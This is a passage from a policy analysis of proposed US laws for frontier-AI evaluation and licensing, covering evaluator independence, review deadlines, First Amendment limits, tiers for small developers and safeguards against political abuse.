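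Government evaluators who work inside a company for years could also lose their independence because they may come to share its engineers' assumptions or hope for a job there. The government could rotate evaluators and bar them from joining the company for a time, though both rules would make recruitment harder. In a mixed system, private teams would do most of the routine tests, and government staff would repeat the ones that could support a blocking order. This would resemble the division of work that Stein and colleagues recommend.

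### What happens when the evaluator runs out of time

The rule for late decisions can determine whether a review has any force. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed framework that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release but let developers release them anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. Under that framework, CAISI could not block a model even if it finished on time. The institute argues that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's ability to keep up with every frontier release.

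Suppose an evaluator can finish 12 reviews a year and developers submit 20 models. If a model is approved automatically when its review is late, eight models a year reach the public without a finished review. Developers would also have a reason to submit documents slowly or launch at busy times. If a model is blocked until its review is finished, eight models are still waiting at the end of the first year, and a newly submitted one would wait about eight months for the reviews ahead of it. Safe models would be delayed because the government hadn't hired enough staff.

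Neither default suits every model. An authority could do a short screening first and let developers deploy models that showed no warning signs if the full review ran late. Models that failed the screening, or whose developers planned to publish the weights, would have to wait for the full review. The review deadline should also be paused while a developer has yet to submit required documents. To discourage endless delay, the law could require the authority to explain any extension in writing and let the developer ask a judge to order a decision.

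FRONTIER avoids this problem by not requiring approval, but this means a developer can release a new model before the IVO has judged it. An IVO has to report only every six months, so a developer that releases a model every two months could launch two between reports. The IVO does monitor the company continuously, and it must warn officials within seven days if it decides that an earlier favourable finding is no longer valid.

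### Whether licensing a model restricts speech

A developer could argue that the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech, forbids the government from requiring licenses for AI models. American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before publication. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a state board that licenses films must decide quickly, go to court if it wants to stop a film, and bear the burden of proof.

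If the same rule applied to AI models, a licensing law with no deadline would be highly vulnerable to a constitutional challenge. So would FRONTIER's 45-day provisional order, because the developer has to sue the government and must wait for a final order before doing so. The July version does let a developer argue immediately that the law itself is unconstitutional. It is less clear whether this exception covers a claim that the law is valid but a particular order violates the developer's rights.

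Courts have not settled whether a model counts as speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel struck down export licensing rules for encryption source code as a restraint on speech, but the court withdrew that decision to rehear the case. In 2025, early in a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a Character.AI chatbot's output as protected speech.

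The government's best answer is that it would be regulating what a model can do, not the ideas it expresses. An agent that shuts down a water plant is acting, even if it does so by producing text. Courts allow some rules that incidentally restrict speech if the rules serve an important purpose unrelated to suppressing ideas. This answer would be stronger for a law that listed specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons, than for one that let officials reject any model they considered "unacceptable". A vague test could let officials reject a chatbot for its political answers, as China's review does openly.

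The free-speech argument is probably strongest for published weights, because posting a file for anyone to study looks more like publishing source code than running a commercial service. Approval before release is also most useful for these models, so a veto may be hardest to defend constitutionally where the safety argument for it is strongest.

### Smaller developers

FRONTIER's sponsors say its tiers reduce the burden on smaller companies. A start-up with $40 million in revenue would not need a yearly audit even if it had spent $2 billion on AI. If it trained a model above the computing threshold, it would still have to publish reports and could face an emergency order.

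The tiers also leave a gap, because a company counts as large or very large only if it passes both the revenue and the spending thresholds. A laboratory that spent $20 billion building a powerful model for its own use, and sold nothing, would need neither an auditor nor an IVO. Yet internal use is one of the dangers FRONTIER is supposed to cover. Requiring audits above a set level of spending, whatever the revenue, would close this gap without affecting ordinary start-ups.

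The computing threshold may also become too lenient, because the Under Secretary can raise it but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally capable models with a tenth of the computing power, neither the audits nor the emergency orders would cover those models until Congress changed the law.

Approval before release could be much harder on a small company than on a large one. Suppose a start-up has $100 million, spends $20 million a month and has no product except the model under review. It would run out of money after five months, while a large competitor could keep selling its older models. A licensing law could reduce this disadvantage by exempting models that are clearly less capable than ones already approved, and by reviewing models first when they are their developer's only product. It should not exempt small companies altogether, because a dangerous model is no safer when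 it comes from a small developer.

### Political abuse

Opponents of a federal veto can point to the accusations of favouritism that followed the June shutdown. The president can fire the Commerce Secretary, and under FRONTIER the Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but can ignore the advice. A president could press the Secretary to block a critic's model or approve a supporter's.

The July version of FRONTIER contains several safeguards against this. The Secretary must give reasons, send each order to Congress within three days and publish final orders, with redactions if necessary. The Secretary must also apply any testing methods the department has published that are relevant to the danger before making a final finding. But the bill does not require the Secretary to publish provisional orders, so a ban like the one in June could begin and end without an official public explanation,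 although Congress would have a copy of the order.

The bill also makes this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers could sue immediately if officials used export controls for that purpose instead. An administration might claim a different reason, such as protecting trade secrets from foreign companies, and the courts would have to decide whether that was the real reason.

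The same clause makes it harder to stop a dangerous model if the Secretary refuses to act. An IVO must refer an imminent risk, but the Secretary has no duty to issue an order, and no other federal official could step in on those grounds. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that a draft bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers, which leaked in October, is much weaker than FRONTIER and might make it legally harder than it is today to prevent a dangerous release.

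Under MONITOR's licensing system, officials could hold back a rival's model by delaying its application, without having to invent an emergency. To help a favoured company, they would have to approve its model and could later be blamed for doing so, whereas under FRONTIER they could help by not blocking it. A law could guard against both kinds of favouritism by requiring officials to publish the test results and reasons behind approvals as well as refusals, and by letting the Under Secretary issue a short blocking order when the Secretary will not.
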